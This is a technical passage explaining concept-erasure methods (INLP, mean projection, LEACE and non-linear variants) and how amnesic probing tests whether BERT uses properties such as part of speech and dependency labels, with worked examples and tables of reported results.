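The converse follows from the gradient. Start with a probe whose weights are zero and whose constant term gives the correct overall proportion $p$ of plural words. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the weights is

$$p(1-p)(\mu_{\text{sing}} - \mu_{\text{plur}}).$$

If the means differ, a small step in the direction $\mu_{\text{plur}} - \mu_{\text{sing}}$ lowers the loss, so some linear probe does better than the constant one.

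The theorem does not limit accuracy. Suppose nine plural words have the value −1 and a tenth has the value 9, while nine singular words have the value 1 and a tenth has −9. Both means are zero, so logistic regression gives every word a 50% chance of being plural. Yet the rule "negative means plural" is right for 18 of the 20 words. Researchers normally train probes by minimising a convex loss, so they would not find this rule.

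The edit guarantees equal means only on the words used to compute it, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Experimenters still need to test it on other words.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, before anyone had proved the equal-means theorem. For a property with two classes, it works as follows:

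1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, and scale its direction $w$ to length 1.
2. Replace every vector $h$ with $h - (w \cdot h)w$, its remainder after projection.
3. Train a new classifier on the remainders and repeat, until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common class.

With more classes, the second step projects the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which every class score equals its constant term. Each projection makes the current classifier useless, but a new classifier can often recover the property from other directions. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, because the projected vectors no longer vary along those.

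### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, replaced the classifier with a subtraction. For two classes, mean projection computes the difference between the class means, $\delta = \mu_{\text{plur}} - \mu_{\text{sing}}$, and projects it out once:

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta \cdot h}{\delta \cdot \delta}\,\delta.$$

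For $n$ classes, it needs $n - 1$ such directions.

A small example shows how this differs from INLP. Belrose and colleagues constructed four vectors whose first coordinate, $x_1$, is 1 or −1 and is unrelated to the property. The second coordinate is $x_2 = x_1 + z$, where $z$ is 1 for plural words and −1 for singular words.

INLP begins by training a classifier. For word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues used a support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between the classes. In this example, $x_2 - x_1$ is 1 for both plural words and −1 for both singular ones, so the direction is $w = (-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Projecting it out moves all four words onto the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$. The plural mean is now $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the singular mean $(-0.5, -0.5)$, so a linear probe can still do better than chance. A second round projects out the diagonal, which moves all four words to $(0, 0)$ and removes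 $x_1$ along with number.

Mean projection needs one step. The plural mean is $(0, 1)$ and the singular mean is $(0, -1)$, so they differ only along the second axis. Setting the second coordinate to zero removes number and preserves $x_1$, leaving one plural and one singular word at $(1, 0)$ and one of each at $(-1, 0)$.

| Word | Original | INLP, round 1 | INLP, round 2 | Mean projection | LEACE |
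|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Singular | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Plural | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Singular | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom row gives the average squared distance between the original and edited vectors. The distance is smallest after the first round of INLP, but that round does not completely remove the property.

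### LEACE

Belrose and colleagues looked for the edit that makes the class means equal while moving the vectors as little as possible. The result is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. It first subtracts the overall mean from each vector. It then whitens the vectors, which means rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. In the whitened space, LEACE projects each vector onto the subspace that accounts for all correlation with the labels. It undoes the whitening for this part of the vector and subtracts the result from the original:

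$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mathbb{E}[h]).$$

Here $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$ is the whitening matrix, computed from the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the vectors. $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening, and $P$ is the projection.

With two classes and an invertible $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mathbb{E}[h])}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

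Like mean projection, this moves every vector parallel to $\delta$, but by a different distance. In the example, mean projection subtracts the whole second coordinate, $x_1 + z$, although only $z$ concerns number. LEACE takes into account that the two coordinates are correlated. The covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the formula subtracts $x_2 - x_1 = z$ from the second coordinate. Both coordinates then equal $x_1$, and the mean squared change is 1 instead of 2. If the coordinates were uncorrelated and had equal variances, the two methods would make the same edit, apart from a constant shift.

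A perpendicular projection moves each vector to the nearest point of the subspace it lands in, so Ravfogel and colleagues argued that it does the least harm. This is true for a given subspace, but an edit can also make the means equal by moving the vectors to a different one. In the example, mean projection moves them to the horizontal axis, while LEACE moves them to the diagonal, which is closer to their original positions on average. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) can make the means equal with a smaller mean squared change than LEACE.

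An oblique projection like this can make individual vectors longer. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, the vectors in some models grew until the computation failed. They solved this by blending LEACE with a perpendicular projection, which still makes the means equal.

### Is mean projection only a heuristic?

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, describe mean projection as heuristic and say that LEACE has stronger theoretical guarantees. For two classes, however, mean projection satisfies the equal-means condition exactly, because it turns the difference $\delta$ between the class means into $\delta - \delta = 0$. Belrose and colleagues make this point themselves. The advantage of LEACE is that it makes the smallest possible edit.

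With more than two classes, the guarantee holds if the experimenter removes the whole subspace spanned by the differences between the means. Projecting out the differences one after another may not remove all of it, because if two of them are not perpendicular, the second projection can restore part of what the first removed.

Outliers are a more serious concern. Haghighatkhah et al. and Dobrzeniecka et al. both warn that a few extreme vectors can pull a class mean away from most of the class. Mean projection will make the class means equal, but a linear rule may still separate most of the words, as in the example with 20 words. LEACE has the same weakness because it relies on the same means. Haghighatkhah et al. proposed using the Tukey median instead, a kind of centre point that outliers barely affect. They proved that, in the worst case, this method forces a linear classifier to make nearly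 as many errors as any method could. But computing the Tukey median takes too much computation for vectors with hundreds of dimensions, so they recommend the mean in practice.

### Why INLP removes so many directions

In experiments on BERT, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used INLP to remove 779 directions for dependency labels, 765 for fine-grained parts of speech and 240 for coarse parts of speech. The first two totals are about as large as the entire space, since BERT-base vectors have 768 dimensions. Mean projection and LEACE needed 41, 45 and 12 directions, one per class, of which at most 40, 44 and 11 can be independent. In a similar comparison with 18 parts of speech, Belrose and colleagues found that 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the property partly readable, while LEACE removed 17.

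Part of the reason is that INLP removes up to one direction per class in every round, and the total of 240 comes from 20 rounds of 12. It needs many rounds because a classifier's direction usually differs from that of the difference between the means. Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain that a support vector machine's direction depends on the words nearest the boundary, while words deeper inside each class have little or no influence. Those deeper words still affect the means. If the angle between $w$ and $\delta$ is $\theta$, a projection along $w$ shortens the difference between the means from $|\delta|$ to $|\delta| \sin\theta$, so a larger angle leaves more of the difference in place. In the four-word example the angle is 45 degrees, and the first round reduces the difference only from 2 to about 1.41.

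Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from their results that gender in word vectors occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. This is compatible with removing it in one step, because a linear probe can read something about a property along any direction that is not perpendicular to $\delta$, and a large space contains many such directions that are perpendicular to one another. In the example, $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ are two such directions, but removing $(0, 1)$ is enough. Even if a model stores the same information in several coordinates, projecting out $\delta$ removes the shared difference from all of them at once.

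INLP can do harm by removing extra directions. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that removal based on a probing classifier can fail. Belrose and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that INLP damages useful parts of the vector that are perpendicular to the property. The loss of $x_1$ in the example is damage of this kind.

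Haghighatkhah and colleagues measured the damage on GloVe, an older set of vectors that gives each word the same vector in every context. Mean projection needed one projection to bring a linear classifier for two genders down to chance, while INLP needed 14 rounds. They then looked at the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words. Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, and the full 35 rounds of INLP changed 43.

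INLP did better than mean projection on one test, apparently because its extra rounds removed more dimensions, regardless of which ones. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgments of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after INLP, but only to 0.385 after mean projection. Most of INLP's increase came between rounds 8 and 14, when little linear information about gender was left. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore followed one mean projection with 34 random projections, and the correlation rose to 0.478 on average.

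### What a non-linear probe can still read

English nouns and verbs provide a simple example of information that all three methods miss. The ending *-s* marks plural nouns but singular verbs. Suppose a vector's first coordinate is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, and its second is 1 for words with the ending and −1 for words without it:

| Word | Vector | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *cats* | (1, 1) | plural |
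| *cat* | (1, −1) | singular |
| *sleeps* | (−1, 1) | singular |
| *sleep* | (−1, −1) | plural |

The plural and singular means are both $(0, 0)$, so number is already linearly removed, and mean projection and LEACE would leave these vectors unchanged. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for plural words and −1 for singular words. A probe with a hidden layer can learn this product and predict number perfectly.

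Even after number has been removed from the vectors, a linear probe can recover it if trained only on nouns. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed the same problem in their data on biographies, where a classifier may be unable to recover gender overall but still succeed among nurses, so they trained each INLP classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. He and colleagues tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. In all four image models they tested, the removed attribute could still be read among images with the same value of the other attribute. They also proved that if two properties are correlated, any edit that linearly removes one of them both overall and within each class of the other must also destroy all linear information about the other.

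The amount of non-linear information that remains varies with the data. In GloVe vectors, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing two genders from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that such a network reached 81.6% after mean projection.

Whether linear removal is enough in a language model depends on where the edit takes place. If only a linear layer follows, it is enough, because that layer cannot multiply coordinates. In the middle of a transformer, the later feed-forward layers are non-linear and could in principle recover number from the product. Belrose and colleagues reply that networks often encode features in linear subspaces, so non-linear removal may be unnecessary. That is plausible for many properties but has to be checked for each one.

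### Attempts at non-linear removal

One way to remove non-linear information is to add new features and then apply a linear method. In the example with *cats* and *sleeps*, adding the product of the coordinates as a third coordinate would make number linearly readable, and mean projection could then remove it. Kernel methods do this with very large sets of features, without computing each feature separately. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) reports that removing gender this way works reasonably well against probes that use the same kernel, but that other kernels and neural networks can still recover it. A different kernel uses different features, and the edit has not made the class means equal for those.

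Another approach trains the edit against a neural probe. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, earlier work found that a newly trained probe could often recover the property even when the original probe could not. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a method that uses the probe's gradient at each vector to choose the direction of the projection, so the direction can differ between vectors.

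In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) introduced LEOPARD, which looks for a projection that makes the classes' whole distributions, and not just their means, match as closely as possible. The experimenter chooses how many dimensions to keep. The method worked better when they applied a version of LEACE first. They tested it on BERT's vectors for short biographies, from which a non-linear probe could predict gender with 99.4% accuracy. Keeping 150 of the 768 dimensions reduced this to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender, but it also reduced accuracy at predicting the person's profession from 80.0% to 65.5%. Profession accuracy fell much less, from 79.3% to 77.3% with a linear classifier, when Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove only linear information about gender from similar vectors.

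Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier non-linear methods with several non-linear probes and reported the accuracy of the best probe. On BERT, even with the best of these methods, that probe scored 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the dataset and on whether BERT had further training for the task. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiments, one of these methods had reduced probe accuracy to within 3 points of chance on the biographies. The two studies used different implementations and probes, which may explain the gap. A probe's failure is weak evidence that a property is gone, since a better probe may still detect it.

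Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks that gradually reduce the statistical dependence between the vectors and the property. It brought their probes' accuracy down to about chance. Removing gender also removed some information about profession, about as much from GPT-2 as from BERT but less from Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-7B. On DeepSeek-7B, removing gender completely reduced profession accuracy only mildly, provided that Obliviator was trained with the profession labels. Akbari and colleagues infer that the size of the loss depends partly on how a particular model encodes the two properties. But amnesic probing should preserve everything except the removed property, not just the information needed for one task like predicting profession, and no set of labels covers all of that.

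### The limits of perfect removal

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information can survive if no probe of any kind can recover the property. Write $h'$ for the edited vector. Perfect removal means that the mutual information $I(h'; z)$ is zero, so that $h'$ reveals nothing at all about the label. The information that $h'$ retains about the original vector then has an upper bound:

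$$I(h'; h) \leq H(h \mid z).$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty that remains about the original vector once its label is known. Suppose there are eight equally likely vectors, four singular and four plural. Identifying one takes 3 bits, or 2 bits if we already know whether it is singular or plural, so an edit that removes number can retain at most 2 bits. It can reach this limit by pairing each singular vector with a plural one and replacing both with a new vector unique to that pair.

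The limit concerns the amount of information, not its usefulness. Pairing *cat* with *cats* would retain as many bits as pairing *cat* with *pianos*, but only the first would be a sensible way to remove grammatical number. The proof also assumes a finite set of possible vectors, which the paper justifies with the example of a fixed vocabulary. This fits GloVe better than BERT, where a word's vector changes with its context. Even with these assumptions, the limit may be unreachable for some data.

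In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to turn each vector into a new one that is independent of the property, and a decoder to reconstruct the original from the new vector and the property's label. If the new vector is fully independent of the property and the reconstruction is perfect, the property has been removed and nothing else has been lost. On BERT's vectors for biographies, their method kept more information about profession than Obliviator did at the same level of gender removal, without using profession labels.

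The proof assumes that the property is independent of everything else in the vector. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that this is an idealisation, and that without independence an encoder cannot both remove the property completely and preserve everything else. In a simulation, small departures from independence did only a little damage, but for grammatical properties the departures may be large, since most words nearly always have the same part of speech. The proof shows what a successful encoder would achieve but does not guarantee that training will find one. The encoder also outputs a new kind of vector, which BERT's next layer was not trained to process. Mean projection and LEACE avoid this problem because their edited vectors stay in the original space.

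Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that no practical method can hide a property from every non-linear probe without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They suspect that erasing a property is at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, a vector could contain the property in encrypted form, and someone without the key could not tell which parts to change.

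## Amnesic probing: testing whether a model uses a property

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by removing it. If a model uses part of speech to predict words, it should predict them less well once part of speech is gone.

Elazar and colleagues ran this test on BERT-base with six properties. Two were part-of-speech labels, one from a coarse set of 12, such as noun and verb, and one from a fine set of 45, which also separates singular nouns from plural ones. The other four were the dependency label, the named-entity label (which marks words in the name of a person, an organisation and so on), whether a word starts a phrase, and whether it ends one.

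They removed each property with INLP, training its classifiers on 100,000 random words from annotated text. They stopped when a new classifier's accuracy came within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. In the main experiments they edited the output of BERT's last layer, so only the word-prediction step came after the edit.

### Measuring the damage

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of words for which BERT gives the correct word the highest probability. Accuracy misses changes that leave the top word in place, so Elazar and colleagues also computed the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P(w)$ is the probability of word $w$ before the edit and $Q(w)$ its probability afterwards, the divergence is

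$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average extra surprisal from using the new probabilities when words actually occur with the old ones. It is zero only if the edit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose BERT gives *is* a probability of 0.8 and *are* 0.2 before the edit, and 0.6 and 0.4 after it. The top word is still *is*, so accuracy stays the same, but the divergence is about 0.09 using natural logarithms.

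Any large edit to a vector can hurt predictions, whatever information it removes. The random-direction control therefore removes the same number of directions as INLP, but picks them at random. If removing INLP's directions hurts predictions more than removing random ones, Elazar and colleagues conclude that INLP's directions mattered for the task. Otherwise, they conclude there is no evidence that BERT uses the property.

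INLP may also remove information that merely correlates with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence when the property is its grammatical role. The gold-label control checks for this by restoring the correct labels. It appends 32 numbers to each edited vector, with a different set for each label, and retrains the word-prediction layer while the rest of BERT stays fixed. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the labels is enough to explain the original drop.

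### Results when BERT can see the word

In the first experiment, BERT received the whole sentence, including the word it had to predict, so it mostly had to reproduce a word from its input. Its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Accuracy after targeted removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
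| Dependency label | 76.00 | 11.44 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 13.22 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 31.76 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entity | 93.53 | 86.09 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Phrase start | 85.12 | 59.25 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Phrase end | 83.09 | 58.51 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Removing 264 random directions lowered BERT's accuracy by less than 5 points, while removing the same number of targeted directions lowered it by 32. The gap is smaller for named-entity labels. It is wider for fine part of speech, but there random removal alone lowered accuracy by almost 38 points, so much of the drop came from the number of directions removed.

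The result for dependency labels is weak evidence about whether the model uses them, because INLP removed 738 of the 768 directions. Removing almost any 738 directions would ruin the predictions, and removing random ones did. Elazar and colleagues nevertheless count dependency labels, along with part of speech and named entities, among the properties that matter for word prediction.

Removing phrase boundaries slightly improved accuracy, and the KL divergence was only 0.01. Elazar and colleagues infer that BERT does not use phrase boundaries at this point, perhaps because earlier layers have already used them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a model may also keep its performance because it holds the same information elsewhere.

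Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, give a reason for caution about null results like this one. They tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs where the answer depends on only two features. One is the relation between two swapped nouns, such as *dog* and *animal*. The other is whether the context preserves or reverses the inference. For example, *a dog barked* implies *an animal barked*, but *no dog barked* does not imply *no animal barked*. In a RoBERTa model with 79.79% accuracy, removing either feature changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Removing the correct answer itself lowered accuracy by only 1.57 points in that model, although it lowered accuracy by 16.53 points in another RoBERTa model.

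Rozanova and colleagues suspect that with so few labels, INLP removes too few directions from a large and redundant vector. RoBERTa's standard classifier has a hidden layer, so the model may instead have extracted the answer non-linearly. Either way, removing features that the task requires had almost no effect. The safest reading of BERT's phrase-boundary result is that the 22 to 36 directions INLP found hardly affect the last step of word prediction, though BERT may still use phrases.

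They also found that results varied widely with the random directions chosen. When they kept only a few random directions and discarded the rest, accuracy with as few as three could match the original or fall far below it. They warn that a single random run is therefore a poor baseline.

### Does probe accuracy predict importance?

Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much removing that property affected the model (rank correlation 0.085, p = 0.87). They take this as evidence against inferring from a probe's accuracy that the model uses a property.

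Their general point is sound, but this correlation adds little support. With six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The result also depends on how the probe is scored. The probe is most accurate on named entities, but always guessing the most common label there is right 86% of the time. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beats such guessing raises the rank correlation with lost accuracy to about 0.77. That figure is no more trustworthy, because properties with many labels tend to leave the probe more room to improve on guessing and also make INLP remove more directions.

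Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained probes on 32 open models with up to 8 billion weights to recover the grammatical links between the words of a sentence. They then tested whether models whose links the probes recovered more accurately also did better on BLiMP, which pairs acceptable sentences with unacceptable ones. None of the three syntax probes significantly predicted overall accuracy on BLiMP.

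Among individual phenomena, only agreement between a pronoun like *himself* and its antecedent showed a significant correlation. Even that may be spurious, because a control probe trained on word similarity could also predict a grammatical test. On some of the hardest pairs, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe found the one link that mattered, such as subject to verb. The probe's success matched the model's in only 40% to 60% of cases. These results show that the syntax a probe can read from a model is a poor guide to the model's grammatical behaviour. Because they concern differences between models, they don't show which properties any one model uses.

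### Hidden words and function words

BERT learned to predict words hidden from it, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with each target word masked. BERT then had to infer the word from its context, and its accuracy before removal was only about 57%.

Coarse part of speech still mattered. Accuracy fell to 33.28% after targeted removal and 54.55% after random removal. Phrase boundaries now had a small effect in the expected direction. Removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.19%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.27%. For dependency labels, the procedure removed 820 directions, more than the vectors have dimensions. Accuracy was exactly 4.67% after both targeted and random removal, probably because nothing useful remained in the vectors and BERT predicted the same word every time.

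The loss of coarse part of speech affected some words far more than others.

| Category of hidden word | Before removal | After targeted removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78.01 | 4.28 | 72.94 |
| Determiner | 82.29 | 16.64 | 83.53 |
| Particle | 96.40 | 18.74 | 95.71 |
| Pronoun | 70.29 | 33.23 | 61.93 |
| Verb | 46.72 | 34.99 | 44.85 |
| Noun | 42.91 | 34.26 | 38.94 |

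Accuracy fell most for function words. English has only a few determiners, so knowing that the hidden word is a determiner nearly identifies it, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands of candidates. The errors fit this explanation. In the sentences Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT's predictions changed from *and*, *of* and *a* to *rotate*, *say* and *final*. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it.

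They then removed single distinctions, such as determiner versus everything else, using 60 rounds of INLP for each. Removing the determiner distinction lowered overall accuracy from 56.98% to 51.04%, while removing the noun distinction lowered it only to 55.79%. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by up to 0.92 points, so the effect for nouns is barely distinguishable from the damage any such edit does.

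### Removing a property from an earlier layer

After a property is removed from a middle layer of BERT, later layers may recover it. To measure this, Elazar and colleagues removed a property from one layer, ran the remaining layers as usual, and trained new probes on their output.

When the words were visible to the model, later layers largely recovered coarse part of speech after INLP removed it from any of the first seven layers. Probe accuracy was 6 to 13 points lower than without the edit, compared with 17 to 46 points lower after removal from the upper layers. Later layers may rebuild the property from the non-linear information that INLP leaves in place, such as clues to the word's identity.

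The pattern was reversed for masked words. After removal from the second layer, probes on later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, close to the 32% from always guessing the most common label. This may be because a masked position starts without the identity of its word, so later layers have less information from which to rebuild the property.

Elazar and colleagues also measured how removing a property from each layer affected the final word prediction, compared with removing random directions. With visible words, removing coarse part of speech did the most harm at layer 11, where it lowered prediction accuracy by 41 points, even though probes could read the property with over 80% accuracy at every layer. With masked words, removing it did the most harm around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only in the later layers. The layers where a property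 is easiest to read are therefore not always the layers where removing it does the most harm.

### Does BERT process language in stages?

These results are relevant to a well-known claim about BERT. Older language software often worked in fixed stages: it labelled parts of speech, then analysed syntax, then identified who did what to whom, and finally linked pronouns to what they refer to. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) found that probes could read the corresponding properties from BERT in much the same order, from lower layers to higher ones.

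One of their measures is the expected layer. They trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement in the probe's score from adding layer $\ell$, and $L$ is the number of layers, the expected layer is

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}.$$

For example, if adding layer 2 improves the score by 10 points, adding layer 8 improves it by 5, and no other layer helps, the expected layer is $(2 \times 10 + 8 \times 5)/15 = 4$.

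Tenney and colleagues noted that some sentences do not follow this order. In a sentence about a player who *smoked Toronto in the playoffs*, probes on the lower layers labelled Toronto as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the probes for semantic roles had identified Toronto as the thing being smoked.

Amnesic probing contradicts the simplest version of the claim, in which early layers process part of speech and later layers no longer need it. When words were visible, removing part of speech hurt BERT's predictions most near the top layers. The evidence on where BERT first uses part of speech is weaker. An edit at layer 3 leaves nine layers to repair the damage, while an edit at layer 11 leaves only one, so a late edit may do more harm even if early layers use the property just as much. Elazar and colleagues also did not control for how many directions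 INLP removed at each layer. When words were masked, the effect of removing part of speech peaked early, which fits the traditional order, but the effect for named entities peaked at layer 4, before the effect for phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, found a problem with the original measurements themselves. The expected layer depends on how many words an example spans. Within every range of lengths, dependency labels had a lower expected layer than named entities in BERT-base, but the order reversed when the test used long-distance dependencies and short names. Varying the lengths could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks.

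The order found also depends on the choice of probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found roughly the traditional order in GPT-2 small using a probe with a hidden layer. When they instead trained a prompt that made GPT-2 produce the labels itself, part of speech came last. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) concluded that the separation into stages lacks conclusive support and that layer depth may not be the best way to explain BERT.

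The idea still has support in newer models. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that deep layers analyse syntax before meaning, and partly confirms it with geometric methods. Elazar and colleagues' results are compatible with this order as an average tendency, but not with a fixed sequence in which each stage finishes before the next begins.

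### Repeating the test with more precise removal

INLP removed so many directions that the damage was hard to interpret. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues therefore repeated the test on BERT-base with mean projection and LEACE, which need to remove only about one direction per label. They covered only dependency labels and the two sets of part-of-speech tags, because the data for the other three properties were not available.

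The table gives their results for visible words, where accuracy before removal was again 94.12%. Each cell shows accuracy after targeted removal, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 / 4.67 | 14.6 / 4.86 | 72.95 / 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 / 93.98 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 86.87 / 94.05 |
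| LEACE | 86.82 / 93.71 | 70.96 / 94.01 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, dependency labels and fine-grained part of speech. By the original study's rule, there is therefore no evidence that BERT uses either property. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot establish the causal link.

Another possible explanation is that the random control removes more dimensions than INLP does. INLP's directions overlap, so it can remove fewer dimensions than the number of directions it reports. In the re-test, removing 779 INLP directions for dependency labels lowered the rank of the data (its number of independent dimensions) by only 629, from 739 to 110. But removing 779 random directions is enough to remove all 768 dimensions, and the resulting accuracy, 4.67%, is the same figure that Elazar and colleagues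 got when apparently nothing was left. For fine-grained part of speech, INLP left 122 dimensions, while the random control left about three.

The random control therefore removed much more than the edit it was meant to match. In the original study, random removal that left 183 dimensions gave 56.47% accuracy, and random removal that left 30 gave 12.31%. A control that left 110 to 122 would probably have given an accuracy between those values and done less damage than INLP. The rank figures are approximate, since one rose after a projection, which should be impossible in exact arithmetic.

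Mean projection and LEACE avoid this problem because they remove so little. For all three properties, targeted removal clearly lowered accuracy, while random removal left it near 94%. Targeted removal was also fairly complete, since probes trained on the edited vectors did about as well as always guessing the most common label, or worse. The pattern was the same for masked words, where mean projection lowered accuracy from 56.98% to 44.61% when removing dependency labels, to 34.20% for fine part of speech and to 48.56% for coarse part of speech. Random removal left it above 56% in each case.

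This control may now be too weak. Vectors vary a lot along the difference between class means, so projecting out that direction changes them more than projecting out a random one does. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the change with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The average similarity to the original vectors was 0.83 after mean projection for dependency labels, compared with 0.97 after removal of 41 random directions.

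The INLP experiment contains a fairer comparison. The random control for coarse part of speech removed 240 directions, which also gave a similarity of 0.83, and accuracy stayed at 90.21%. Mean projection for dependency labels changed the vectors by about the same amount but left accuracy at 79.49%. For coarse part of speech, mean projection changed the vectors less (similarity 0.91) but still lowered accuracy more than the random control did. The effect of mean projection is therefore not just a result of how far it moves the vectors.

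### Which of the original conclusions survive

The finding that coarse part of speech matters for word prediction holds up with all three removal methods and with both visible and masked words. The original evidence for fine part of speech and dependency labels was weak, but mean projection and LEACE support the same conclusion for them.

The original effects were much larger than those found with other removal methods. Removing dependency labels reduced performance by 87 points with INLP, about 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Most of the original loss must have come from other information that INLP removed. Mean projection and LEACE also differ from each other, which shows that the measured importance of a property depends on the edit. Mean projection also removes coordinates that merely correlate with the property, so its larger losses probably include some unrelated damage.

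The properties' order of importance also changed. Dependency labels seemed to matter most with INLP, but fine-grained part of speech did with the other two methods. Elazar and colleagues had declined to rank the properties because INLP removed a different number of directions for each, and the re-test supports that caution.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues again found large losses for determiners, conjunctions and pronouns, and little or no loss for verbs. Particles were an exception because INLP affected them, but mean projection and LEACE did not. The reported percentages suggest that some categories contained only a few words, so the results for individual categories are rough.

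The evidence for the findings on named entities, phrase boundaries and individual layers still comes only from INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run for each experiment in the re-test, but say that other runs gave similar results.

### Why restored labels can beat the original model

The gold-label control often raised accuracy above that of unedited BERT. The table shows accuracy on visible words after the labels were restored; unedited BERT scored 94.12%.

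| Removal method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 73.78 | 92.68 | 97.26 |
| INLP, re-test | 87.06 | 92.23 | 96.56 |
| Mean projection | 96.75 | 96.81 | 96.80 |
| LEACE | 96.58 | 96.83 | 96.79 |

The control does more than undo the removal, because its labels come from the annotated text and are correct even where BERT's own encoding was wrong or uncertain. Retraining the word-prediction layer can also improve accuracy by itself. When Elazar and colleagues added labels to unedited vectors and retrained in the same way, accuracy rose 3 to 4 points above the original. Removing phrase boundaries did not lower accuracy, yet the control still raised it to about 97%.

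The right baseline is therefore the accuracy of an intact model with the same labels and retraining, about 97% or 98%. Against this baseline, mean projection and LEACE leave little unexplained damage. INLP reaches 92% for fine part of speech, which is about 5 points short but looks like a nearly complete recovery when compared with 94.12%.

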